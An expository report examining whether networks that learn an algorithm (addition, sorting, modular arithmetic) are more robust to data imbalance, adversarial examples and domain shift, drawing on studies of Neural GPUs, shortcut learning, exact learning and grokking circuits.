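# Does learning the underlying algorithm make neural networks more robust to data imbalance, adversarial examples and domain shift?

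## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs the network on examples and gradually changes the weights until its answers match the correct ones. The network may end up computing the rule that makes those answers correct, or it may rely on regularities that hold in the examples and perhaps nowhere else. Some researchers expect a network that computes the rule to cope better with uneven training data, inputs designed to cause errors, and unfamiliar conditions.

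Addition illustrates the difference. The method taught in school works from right to left, adding one column at a time and carrying a one when a column comes to ten or more. Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, trained a network to follow this method. They gave it a scratch pad with four pointers (one for each of the two numbers, one for the carries and one for the answer) and trained it on step-by-step records of the procedure, for sums of up to 20 digits. The network then got every sum right at every length they tried, up to 3,000 digits. They also trained a standard sequence-to-sequence network, which reads the sum as one string of characters and produces the answer as another, without seeing the steps in between. It was reliable only for one or two digits and never got as far as 20. Presumably it had learned some association between inputs and answers rather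 than the rule for addition.

The contrast is not clear-cut, though, because much of what looks like learning the rule can depend on how the experimenter lays out the problem. Reed and de Freitas reversed the digits, so that the units came first, and had a network of the second type write each digit of the answer as soon as it had read the matching column. It handled numbers just over 2,000 digits long. When they stacked the columns but held back the answer until the end, the same type of network barely got beyond five digits.

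### One claim, two strengths

Yan, Swersky and colleagues (2020) state the claim plainly in *Neural Execution Engines*. They trained networks on the building blocks of sorting and path-finding procedures, using lists of at most eight numbers and graphs of at most eight nodes, and found near-perfect accuracy on lists and graphs of a hundred. In a closing paragraph on wider consequences, they write that strongly generalising systems are "inherently more reliable", then make the stronger claim that such systems "would not be subject to issues of data imbalance, adversarial examples, or domain shift".

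The claim can be read as comparative or absolute. The comparative claim is that a network that has learned the algorithm for a task handles data imbalance, adversarial examples and domain shift better than one that has learned patterns for the same task. The absolute claim is that a network that has learned the algorithm is robust. The first can easily be true while the second is false. A network that fails on one adversarial input in a thousand is far more robust than one that fails on half of them, but it might still be too unreliable for medicine, the application Yan and colleagues have in mind.

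The two claims also need different evidence. A single counterexample refutes the absolute claim, provided that the network has really learned the algorithm, which a defender can always deny. Testing the comparative claim requires two networks that differ in what they have learned and as little as possible in anything else. The two adders are a poor pair for this test because only one of them was trained on the worked steps.

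The sentence in *Neural Execution Engines* is a prediction. Yan and colleagues tested their networks on longer lists, larger graphs and numbers held out of training, but they did not attack the networks or skew the training data. They add in the same paragraph that if the underlying algorithm rests on wrong assumptions, a network that has learned it faithfully will reproduce them. Even in its absolute form, then, the claim is only that the network will agree with the algorithm, whether or not the algorithm is right.

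### Shortcuts and rules

A network that has learned a rule and one that has learned a pattern can perform equally well when the test data resemble the training data. The *training distribution* is the set of probabilities with which inputs and answers occur in the training data. For the adders, it covers sums of up to 20 digits. Testing on fresh examples from the same distribution can show that a network has merely memorised its training set, but it shows little else. An *out-of-distribution* test uses inputs that differ systematically from the training data, such as sums of 100 digits.

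In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than random guessing on pictures that broke the arrangement, because it had learned to sort pictures by position rather than shape.

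Position is a *shortcut* here, meaning a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not the rule, and that can fail on other data. At least three rules fitted the training pictures equally well: shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). The network therefore made no mistake in learning position rather than shape. It learned position because of its own design. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have taken this shortcut.

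*Algorithmic generalisation*, by contrast, means that a network gives right answers far outside its training data because it computes the rule that defines the task. The carrying network at 3,000 digits is an example if it really does work by carrying. Its right answers are evidence of this, but not proof. A network can also change from using patterns to computing the rule long after it has fitted its training data, which is known as grokking.

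Two sorting networks make a better-matched pair than the two adders. In *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs*, Li, Gimeno and colleagues (2020) trained both networks to sort lists of 10 to 20 elements by imitating a hand-written procedure. The first network was given all pairwise comparisons at every step and could swap any two elements. The second was given only a few positions and their neighbours, and could swap an element only with the next one. Both sorted every test list within the training range. At 40, 50 and 1,000 elements, the first network solved none and the second solved all of them. Perhaps more telling, the first network solved only 72% of lists of five elements. A sorting procedure does not get worse on shorter lists, so whatever this network had learned was tied to the list lengths it was trained on. The networks also differed in architecture and instruction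 set, so even this pair differs in several ways at once.

Teaching a network an algorithm step by step also doesn't guarantee that the network learns it. Petar Veličković works in neural algorithmic reasoning, which trains networks to carry out classical algorithms such as shortest-path search. In The Gradient's *Neural algorithmic reasoning*, he reports that graph networks readily overfit to the training inputs and learn "clever hacks" instead of the procedure they were supposed to execute.

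The claim assumes that there is a rule to learn. Adding and sorting have rules that anybody can write down, but telling cows from sheep doesn't, at least not in a form anyone could check a network against. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder" and mostly can't be formalised for complex problems. So the claim is precise for exact tasks and becomes vaguer as tasks get closer to ordinary perception.

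### The ground in between

Many networks learn something between the algorithm and a pattern. They compute the rule on part of its domain and are unreliable on the rest.

The Neural GPU is a network that applies the same small filters to its input as many times as the input is long, and it can learn to add. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) found that their trained models got more than 99% of random sums right at lengths far beyond those in training, even when a single wrong digit counted as a failure. But the models failed when a carry had to travel a long way, as in adding 1 to 9,999,999, so their high accuracy on random sums did not show that they had fully learned the algorithm. In random binary sums, the chance of a carry running for *k* places is 2⁻ᵏ, and the models typically failed after about 20 places. In decimal sums, the chance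 is 10⁻ᵏ, and most failed after 6. Both limits correspond to about one case in a million, which is roughly where random training data would stop supplying examples.

Adding long carries to the training set helped only up to a point. When the training sums had 20 digits, the model usually handled carries of length 20 but not 30. Price and colleagues then trained the decimal adder 1,121 times, varying only the random seed. In 94% of the runs, the error rate passed 50% at carries of 7 to 9 digits. In 5.5%, it didn't pass 50% until carries of at least 33 digits, and the best run reached 112. Hardly any runs fell in between. The same architecture trained on the same task can therefore end up at quite different points of the range, even though nearly all of the runs would get excellent scores on an ordinary random test.

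In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, mainly the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, answer prompts such as 226 − 68. They found single units that each respond to a rough numerical pattern. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes the numbers in that range slightly more likely as answers. Others respond when one of the two numbers falls within a certain range. No unit works out 158, but enough of them raise its likelihood to make it the model's answer. About 91% of the most influential units fitted some such description. Nikankin and colleagues call the result a "bag of heuristics" and count it as neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation. The heuristics aren't quite shortcuts in the star-and-moon sense either, since many of them are true of arithmetic in general, but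 they are coarse and give the right answer only where enough of them overlap.

Saying that a network "has learned the algorithm" therefore usually means that the rule covers some share of the domain, so the claim about robustness should also be a matter of degree.

### Where "strong generalisation" comes from

Much of the literature uses the phrase *strong generalisation* for what this report calls algorithmic generalisation, but the phrase has shifted in meaning. It comes from program induction, the field that tries to recover a program from examples of its behaviour. Reed and de Freitas had used it by 2015. They trained a network on arrays of up to 20 numbers and called its generalisation strong because it could sort arrays of up to 60. A rival model that failed beyond 25 showed only weak generalisation. At 60, their network began to sweep across the array the wrong number of times. So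 "strong" meant that a network could sort arrays much longer than its training examples, but not arrays of any length.

Two years later, in the blog post *Expressivity, Trainability, and Generalization in Machine Learning*, Eric Jang (2017) drew a general distinction between weak and strong generalisation. He defines weak generalisation as performance on small perturbations of the training distribution, and strong generalisation as performance after a large shift, as long as the new data come from the same underlying process. He treats adversarial attacks mainly as the hardest test of weak generalisation, because the alterations are barely perceptible and the altered pictures can be treated as coming from the original distribution. He adds that an opponent can also test strong generalisation by steering a system into situations its training never covered.

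By 2020 the definitions had become stricter. Li and colleagues define strong generalisation as correctness beyond the training distribution, and Yan and colleagues define it as performing the task regardless of the input distribution. Yan's definition implies robustness to attack, because a distribution can put all its weight on a single adversarial input, and the network must be correct on that input too. Jang's definition doesn't imply robustness, because a network could extrapolate well and still fail when its inputs are slightly altered. Someone who shows that a network handles longer inputs, calls this strong generalisation and concludes that the network resists attack is therefore using two different definitions of the term.

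### Three questions about where the errors lie

The three kinds of robustness are easier to tell apart using a classifier's *error set*, *E*, which *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) defines as all the inputs the classifier gets wrong. Ordinary test error is the probability that an input from the training distribution falls in *E*. Each kind of robustness concerns something different about the same set.

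*Data imbalance* means that some classes, inputs or groups are much rarer in the training data than others, as when a face-recognition system trains mostly on faces from the majority population. The question here is whether *E* is concentrated in the rare cases. Average accuracy barely reflects such errors, since a network can be wrong about every member of a group that makes up one case in a thousand and still score 99.9%. The Neural GPU's trouble with long carries is the same problem in a task with an exact rule.

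*Domain shift* means that the inputs in use come from a different distribution than the training inputs. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there. The relevant probability is now that of *E* under the new distribution, *q*. Errors that were rare in training can be common under *q*.

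An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. For example, changes to a photograph that are too faint to see can make a classifier report a different object. Adversarial robustness depends on whether any error in *E* is within the attacker's reach, and hardly on how likely that error is to occur by chance. Ford and colleagues measure it as the probability that a normal input *x* is further than some small distance ε from its nearest error, or P[*d*(*x*, *E*) > ε].

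Errors that are rare under random noise can still lie very close to the original image. Suppose a linear classifier takes a small colour image made up of 3,072 numbers, and we add random noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 to each number. A typical noisy copy is about 5.54 away from the original. If the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, the nearest error is at a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(0.01), or about 0.23, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. That is more than twenty times closer than a typical noisy copy. Ford and colleagues found that the neural image classifiers they tested approximately followed this relation. An attacker who can search for the nearest error therefore has a much easier task than the 1% error rate implies.

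In exact tasks, inputs that are close together can have different right answers, since changing one digit in a sum changes the result. Testing robustness on these tasks therefore requires a *sound perturbation*, a change after which the right answer is provably known, such as writing zeros in front of a number. Price and colleagues tried this on multiplication. A Neural GPU that computed 2 × 2 correctly got it wrong when each 2 had 99 zeros in front, and one trained model failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits written this way. They say such failures resemble adversarial examples, although finding them took little searching.

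The three kinds of robustness are related, but improvement in one is at best weak evidence of improvement in the others. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered to make the current model fail, also improved accuracy under random noise. But *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022) reports that such training does not necessarily improve accuracy in a domain absent from the training data, even though the resistance to attack often carries over to that domain.

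The exception is a network whose error set *E* is empty. It makes no errors on rare cases or under any new distribution, and an attacker has none to find, so the absolute claim is true of it more or less by definition. If *E* contains any errors, robustness depends on where they lie, and the comparative claim needs separate evidence for imbalance, shift and attack.

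## Why would a learned algorithm be more robust than learned patterns?

An algorithm guarantees that any input meeting its *precondition* will produce an output meeting its *postcondition*. For a sorting algorithm, the precondition might be that the input is a finite list of integers in memory that the algorithm can modify, and the postcondition is that the same memory ends up holding the same integers in ascending order. The guarantee covers every such list, including lists unlike any that the algorithm's inventor looked at.

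In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Veličković and Blundell (2021) base their case for teaching algorithms to networks on this property. They point out that a trained network has no such guarantee for lists of every length, or even for all lists of one length. They argue that if networks could imitate algorithms better, deep learning could generalise the way algorithms do. *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) similarly contrasts algorithms, which generalise to any input that meets their preconditions, with networks, which usually struggle out-of-distribution. This argument concerns larger or unfamiliar inputs, and Yan and colleagues extended it to data imbalance and adversarial attacks.

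### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. *Learnability*: training can produce a network that computes the rule for the task.
2. *Correctness*: the rule gives the right answer on every input in its domain.
3. *Coverage*: shifted or altered inputs are still in that domain, and their right answers still follow the rule.
4. *Execution*: the network carries out the rule exactly on those inputs.

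By coverage and correctness, the rule gives the right answer for every input in the domain, including inputs from a new distribution or an adversary. By execution, the network gives the same answer as the rule. The error set *E* therefore contains no inputs from the domain, so the network makes no errors on rare inputs, under any shift within the domain, or after any sound perturbation.

A shortcut breaks the argument at correctness. Nothing was wrong with the star-and-moon network's execution, but position had stopped predicting the answer.

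Coverage is easy to overlook because it holds almost automatically in addition and sorting. Veličković and Blundell give an example where it fails. In 1955, Harris and Ross reduced a railway network to a graph with a single capacity for each link to find the network's bottleneck, and they conceded that estimating those capacities was "to a considerable extent, an art". An algorithm run on that graph will return a perfect answer for the graph, but that answer may be of no use for the railway. The rule itself can also change. As Veličković notes in The Gradient, a request for the optimal route from A to B might mean the cheapest or least polluting route, in which case a flawless shortest-path search minimizes the wrong quantity.

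Learnability and execution are separate premises, because a network can have a working mechanism for the rule that still fails on some inputs.

### An adder that loses long carries

Suppose a network adds ten-digit numbers correctly except when a carry has to pass through five or more consecutive digit pairs that each sum to 9. Such a pair passes on a carry only if it receives one, so with a longer run of these pairs, the network needs information from digits further to the right.

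On random digits, allowing leading zeros, it fails on about 1 in 44,000 sums. Of the 100 possible digit pairs, 45 sum to 10 or more, so a given column starts a carry with probability 0.45. Ten pairs sum to 9, so the next five columns all sum to 9 with probability 10⁻⁵. The carry can start in any of the five rightmost columns and still have five columns ahead of it. Two such runs can't occur in the same sum, because the second would have to start in a column that must sum to 9 for the first run. The five probabilities therefore add, and the error rate is exactly 5 × 0.45 × 10⁻⁵.

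This network has learned to add by most standards, but it still fails on 9,999,999,999 + 1, where the carry has to pass through nine columns.

Real networks have failed in much the same way. The Neural GPUs that lost long carries are one example. Another is the one-layer transformer analysed in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023). Transformers are the type of network behind current language models. This one works out each digit of the answer separately and can handle a carry through one column that sums to 9, but not through several in a row. A follow-up, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), gives the example of 555 + 446, which the one-layer model works out as 901. The one-layer model in that paper got 12,621 of a million five-digit sums wrong, or 1.26%. If it failed whenever a carry had to pass through two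 or more columns, the calculation above would predict an error rate of 3 × 0.45 × 10⁻², or 1.35%, so the missing step accounts for roughly all of the errors.

*Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) reports that when transformers were tested on 20-digit sums, longer than any they had trained on, almost all the failures involved at least three carries, two of them consecutive. Longer runs of carries made no further difference, so a carry that fades with distance doesn't seem to explain these errors.

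### What a small error rate guarantees

When execution is only nearly exact, *E* is small but not empty. Write *P* for the training distribution, *Q* for the distribution in use, and *r* for the largest value of *Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*) over all inputs *x*. This ratio, the *density ratio* (in general d*Q*/d*P*), is how many times more common an input has become. Then

*Q*(*E*) = Σ *Q*(*x*) = Σ [*Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*)] × *P*(*x*) ≤ *r* × *P*(*E*),

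with both sums running over the inputs in *E*. If no input has become more than ten times as common, the error rate can't have grown more than tenfold.

This guarantee weakens quickly as the inputs shift away from the training distribution. Suppose the adder gets inputs whose columns sum to 9 twice as often as in training, with the other digit pairs keeping their relative frequencies. A sum in which all ten columns add up to 9 is now 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as common, so the bound on the error rate is 2.3%. The actual rate is 0.064%, far below the bound but still 28 times the training rate. If columns sum to 9 half the time, *r* is nearly ten million and the bound exceeds 100%, which makes it useless, while the actual rate is 3.9%. The bound covers only changes in how often familiar inputs occur, so it doesn't cover length generalisation. If the new inputs include eleven-digit numbers, which had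 probability zero in training, no finite *r* exists.

The same inequality applies to data imbalance. If a group makes up a share *g* of the training distribution, restricting *Q* to that group gives *r* = 1/*g*, so the error rate within the group is at most *P*(*E*)/*g*. A group that makes up 1% of the data can have up to a hundred times the average error rate. Long-carry sums make up 1 in 44,000 of the distribution. The bound on their error rate is 100%, and the adder reaches it by getting all of them wrong. It may have had no examples to learn from, since a training set of 10,000 random sums has about an 80% chance of containing none.

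Density ratios don't limit an opponent, who doesn't draw inputs at random and needs to reach only one point of *E*. Here the opponent can turn any sum into a failure by picking six neighbouring columns and changing digits where necessary, so that the rightmost column adds up to at least 10 and the other five each add up to 9. The perturbation is sound because an ordinary calculator gives the right answer to the altered sum. An opponent who can alter only one column still succeeds on about one random sum in a thousand, more than forty times the ordinary error rate.

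The weights of the network are the same in every row of this table:

| Where the sums come from | Share the network gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Random digits | 0.002% |
| Columns sum to 9 twice as often | 0.064% |
| Columns sum to 9 half the time | 3.9% |
| A balanced test, half of it long-carry sums | 50% |
| Random digits, then an opponent who can alter one column | about 0.1% |
| Random digits, then an opponent who can alter six columns | 100% |

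Robustness depends as much on which changes an attacker can make as on the network. An attacker who could only swap the two numbers would never cause a new failure in this adder, because swapping leaves every column total unchanged. The adder would therefore get a perfect score on a robustness test that used only swaps.

The bound depends only on *r* and *P*(*E*), so an adder with a nearly complete algorithm and a network full of patterns get the same guarantee if they have the same test error. Any extra robustness from learning the algorithm has to come from which inputs the network gets wrong, and the four premises don't determine that. A nearly complete algorithm may well fail in a way that someone can describe in a sentence, as this one does. A designer can then add the missing cases to the training data, but an opponent can just as easily write down failing sums without any search.

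### Can training find the exact rule?

The gap between the two claims would close if training reliably left *E* empty. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) call this *exact learning* in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, and contrast it with ordinary statistical learning, which aims for a low average error on one distribution. They show that exact learning is equivalent to doing well under the worst possible distribution. When each answer is either right or wrong, the worst-case error is 0 if *E* is empty and 1 if it isn't, because a distribution can put all its weight on a single input the model gets wrong.

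György and colleagues' main negative result is that a learner needs many random examples to distinguish two rules that rarely disagree. Suppose one rule outputs yes if the left of two *m*-bit binary numbers is at least as large as the right, and another outputs yes only if it is strictly larger. The rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens with probability 2⁻ᵐ on random bits. No learner can tell which rule produced the answers until the training data include an equal pair, which takes on the order of four billion examples for 32-bit numbers. More generally, if two rules disagree with probability δ, then with fewer than 1/(2δ) examples any learner has at least a one in four chance of failing to identify one of them. They prove this for yes-or-no rules, but the same reasoning applies to the adder. Full addition and addition without long carries disagree on one in 44,000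 sums, so about 22,000 random sums are too few to distinguish them reliably.

The theorem says only that a learner fails on *at least one* of the two rules, so a learner could still prefer the right one, just as nobody who learns to add from a few dozen sums concludes that carries stop after four columns. György and colleagues address this possibility with a symmetry argument. Swapping the two numbers and reversing the answers turns "at least as large" into "strictly larger", so a learner that treats all input positions alike and both answers alike has no basis for preferring either rule. Standard fully connected networks trained by gradient descent have these symmetries when their last layer starts from suitably symmetric random weights, and György and colleagues derive a similar result for transformers.

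This answer works well for comparison, but it is less convincing for addition. Dropping long carries is not a mirror image of adding, and a network designed to repeat one step in every column is biased toward the complete rule even if its training data contains no long carries. The carrying network that Reed and de Freitas trained on worked steps is an example. So learnability seems to depend much more on what the designer builds into the network or shows it than on the number of random examples.

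Choosing training examples well can also greatly reduce how many are needed. György and colleagues prove that for any linear rule on *d* binary inputs, some set of at most 2*d* + 2 examples is enough for a maximum-margin classifier (which puts its boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side) to learn exactly that rule. For two 32-bit numbers, *d* is 64, so 130 chosen examples can replace billions of random ones. György and colleagues don't expect this to transfer to a neural network, which would need many more. They also cite work by Van den Broeck in which a transformer started with weights that solved a logical reasoning task exactly, but no longer solved it exactly after ordinary training on that same task.

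Quirke and colleagues got more encouraging results. They altered 60% of their training data to include more edge cases, mainly long carries and borrows. Without this change, only about 3 in 10,000 of their ten-digit problems would have been in the class with the deepest cascades. They also used two layers instead of one. Their ten-digit adder made no errors on a million test sums, and most of their other adders did about as well. Both changes seem to have mattered, because with a single layer, adding hard examples sped up training but didn't lower the final loss. The same general approach gave 1 failure per million at 13 digits, 199 at 14 and 10 at 15, so even a good approach doesn't guarantee that a network will execute the algorithm correctly.

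Veličković and Blundell train a network to approximate an algorithm's outputs, and they count it as an advantage that the network is more malleable than the algorithm and can adapt to data. This flexibility is in tension with the algorithm's guarantee, because a network that departs from the algorithm, even for good reason, doesn't automatically keep the guarantee.

### Robustness as evidence of an algorithm

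Hashemi, Teska and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical Attention*, argue in the opposite direction, using robustness as evidence that a network has learned an algorithm. They use two established tests, length generalisation (staying accurate on longer inputs) and value generalisation (staying accurate on numbers of a size absent from training). They add a third, adversarial generalisation (staying accurate when an opponent alters the inputs within a fixed limit). They treat the third as a test of whether a model has "internalized genuine algorithmic structure", and regard success on all three as strong evidence that it has.

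In an exact task, where correctness and coverage are guaranteed, a network that fails after a sound perturbation is not executing the rule on that input. Success is weaker evidence that a network is executing the rule, because it depends on how hard the test was. The adder that loses long carries would pass a value test if all the sums had short carries, and would pass any number of attacks by swapping. Hashemi and colleagues' own network beat standard transformers on most of their tests but was not exact.

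Part of Hashemi and colleagues' case for their network has little to do with algorithms. Standard transformers weigh their inputs with an exponential function, so a small change in one score can have a large effect on the weights. Their network replaces this with operations built from maximum and addition. With a suitable measure of distance, changing the input to these operations by ε changes the output by at most ε. A function with this stability can still be wrong everywhere, and an exact rule can be very unstable, as when a comparison of two numbers flips because one has grown by 1. The network therefore has two possible sources of robustness, and good results under attack don't show which one is responsible.

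### The case for treating robustness separately

On the opposing view, robustness is a property of its own, and designers have to train for it or prove it rather than expect it to come with the algorithm. The training objective is the best reason to think so. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, and long-carry sums contribute to that average only in proportion to their frequency, which is 1 in 44,000. Adversarial training minimises a different quantity, the average over training inputs *x* of the *worst* loss within the opponent's reach:

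minimise over the weights θ: average over *x* of max over allowed changes δ of *L*(θ, *x* + δ).

An opponent who can rewrite six columns could turn every training sum into a long-carry sum, which the network would then have to handle.

For exact tasks, though, adversarial training brings a network closer to the algorithm as well as making it harder to attack. György and colleagues take the term "exact learning" from work by Dana Angluin in 1988, in which a learner proposes a rule and a teacher answers with a counterexample if there is one. An opponent who searches for sound perturbations acts as the teacher, because each failure the opponent finds gives the network a correct example of the rule to train on. It is still disputed whether this search ever finishes. Training against a limited set of changes removes only the errors those changes expose, and the network may still fail on changes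 just outside the set. In perception, an opponent can't act as the teacher in this way, because no rule gives the right answer to an altered picture.

György and colleagues argue that as societies give AI systems more to do, even an unlikely mistake becomes unacceptable if it could be catastrophic. They apply this even to a future in which larger models and better benchmarks have gradually removed the embarrassing mistakes and left systems that are coherent for nearly all practical purposes. Whether a rare mistake is acceptable depends a great deal on who supplies the inputs. One wrong sum in 44,000 may be tolerable in a tool that adds up ordinary figures, but not where somebody profits from finding the wrong one.

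Testing a network on every possible input would prove that it is correct, but this is impractical even for small problems. György and colleagues note that verifying a network that compares two *m*-bit numbers could require running it on all 2²ᵐ inputs. A ten-digit adder has 10²⁰ possible inputs, and checking them all at a billion sums a second would take about 3,000 years. They suggest using formal verification instead, perhaps starting from an analysis of the network's internal workings, and methods from adversarial robustness research that make a network easier to certify.

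## How can one tell whether a network has learned an algorithm?

If the only sign that a network has learned the algorithm is that it does well on unfamiliar inputs, then the claim that learning the algorithm makes networks robust to domain shift is true by definition. Any network that failed under a shift would not count as having learned the algorithm.

Using a network's behaviour to judge whether it has learned an algorithm is circular only when the test measures the same thing that the claim predicts. A researcher could select networks that add correctly at five times the training length, then attack them by writing zeros in front of the numbers, and the networks might resist the attack or fail. But anyone who, like Hashemi and colleagues, counts resistance to attack as evidence that a network has learned an algorithm can't then present that resistance as a benefit of learning one.

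An independent test requires evidence other than the network's answers. Researchers have tried to reverse-engineer the computation from a network's weights, and in a few cases they have proved that a network is correct on every input.

### What behaviour can show

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply an argument that the philosopher Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has only added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quus", a function that gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. The answers therefore don't determine whether the person's rule gives 125 or 5 for 68 and 57. Testing the person on numbers up to 1,000 leaves the same problem, because another function could match addition up to 1,000 and differ above it. Barman and colleagues conclude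 that success on a finite out-of-distribution test can't establish that a model has learned the rule.

The Neural GPUs that failed on long carries computed addition on most of the domain and something else on the rest. That function is rather like quus, even though quus looks contrived.

A trained network's weights fix its answer to every input it can accept, so there is a fact about whether those answers match addition, and robustness depends only on that fact. Kripke denies that any fact about a person, including how they are disposed to answer, settles what they mean by "plus", but this question doesn't depend on whether he is right. The difficulty here is practical, because there are far too many inputs to try. Other behavioural tests, such as checking whether attacks on one network also fool another, also can't cover every input.

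Wrong answers are stronger evidence than right ones about whether a network has learned an algorithm, but they can be hard to explain. In experiments by Barman and colleagues, models added almost perfectly within their training lengths and collapsed beyond them, and six remedies from the literature at best moved the collapse to longer lengths. They argue that a model that had the rule but ran short of memory or precision should get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse suggests that it never had the rule. That inference isn't safe, because a network with a correct rule for each column would also fail suddenly if it had never learned to locate digits beyond its training lengths.

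### Grokking and the modular-addition circuit

In a well-known attempt to look inside a network, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023) trained small transformers on clock arithmetic. The networks had to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 makes 7. They trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

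The networks soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, their accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed jump in 2022 and named it *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights of one network how it was adding. It's easiest to picture a dial with 113 marks, about 3.19° apart:

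1. *Numbers become angles.* The number *a* becomes the angle *wa*, where *w* is 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*. With *k* = 1, 100 is at 318.6° and 20 is at 63.7°. The network stores each angle as its cosine and sine.
2. *The angles combine.* The network computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) as cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and the sine by the matching identity. In the example this gives the cosine and sine of 382.3°, which is the same direction as 22.3°. A full turn of the dial subtracts 113 automatically.
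3. *The network reads off the answer.* Each candidate *c* gets the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is the right answer. Here that is 7, whose mark is at 22.3°.

On a single dial, the right answer scores 1, barely more than the marks on either side of it, which score 0.998. The network used five dials, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up their scores. A wrong answer that is close to the right one on one dial is usually far from it on another. If all five dials count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

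A formula that fits a network's activity might describe only a by-product of the computation. Nanda and colleagues therefore used *ablation*, removing or replacing part of a network and measuring the effect. They replaced 433 of the 512 units in the network's middle layer with the trigonometric formulas that described them. The loss (the measure of error that training minimises) rose by only 3%, and accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, but removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Blocking the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of those frequencies raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that comes from treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

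The same ablations, applied at earlier points in training, showed that grokking began with the network memorising its training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. From then until about pass 9,400, the trigonometric circuit grew while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. The memorised solution faded and the test loss fell only after that. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised solution as noise that hampered the general one. For thousands of passes, the network therefore contained much of a working algorithm that no test of its answers would have revealed.

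The memorised solution faded because of *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. Without this or a similar penalty, Nanda and colleagues' networks didn't grok at all. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that the general circuit needs smaller weights than memorisation to give equally confident answers. Memorisation also needs larger weights with every extra training pair, while the general circuit doesn't, which implies a critical dataset size above which weight decay favours the general circuit.

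Studies of modular addition have repeatedly found the circular arrangement of numbers, which *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls a robust regularity. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking and the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures.

This is strong evidence that ordinary training can produce an algorithm nobody built in, but weak evidence about robustness, because the task leaves almost no room for a shift. The network cannot take the number 113 as an input, and it cannot be given longer sums. A new distribution can only change how often each of the 12,769 pairs appears, and an attacker can only swap one pair for another. Anyone can check whether the network is right on every pair by running them all, without understanding its algorithm.

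### Disputes over the same weights

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks can solve modular addition in more than one way. Nanda and colleagues' procedure, which they call the Clock, must multiply the two inputs' sines and cosines. A transformer can do this through attention, which weighs and combines information from different positions. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention weights at a constant, the network seemed to use a different procedure, which they call the Pizza.

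The Pizza procedure takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the dial. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 all add up to 4 o'clock, and all three midpoints lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by identifying the midpoint's line. The procedure is weak on pairs directly opposite each other, such as 5 and 11, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line.

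Zhong and colleagues used 59 numbers, so no pair was exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still gave weak signals. In the complete network, several dials made up for one another's weak pairs, and accuracy was 100%. Accuracy fell to 32.8% when they kept only one dial and to 91.4% when they kept three. A standard network, which they took to be a Clock, stayed at 100% with three. The two networks therefore differed in how well they withstood damage, even though both had perfect accuracy when complete.

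Many of their networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left most of the other solutions unexplained. So even if a network gets modular addition right, we can't infer from that which procedure it uses or where that procedure is fragile.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different. They downloaded two networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one classed as a Clock and one as a Pizza, then grouped the units by frequency and analysed each group as a whole. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the units' inputs, and in those dimensions the inputs formed the filled disc expected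 of a Pizza. Both networks also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a mark of the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues that the various circuits implement one abstract algorithm.

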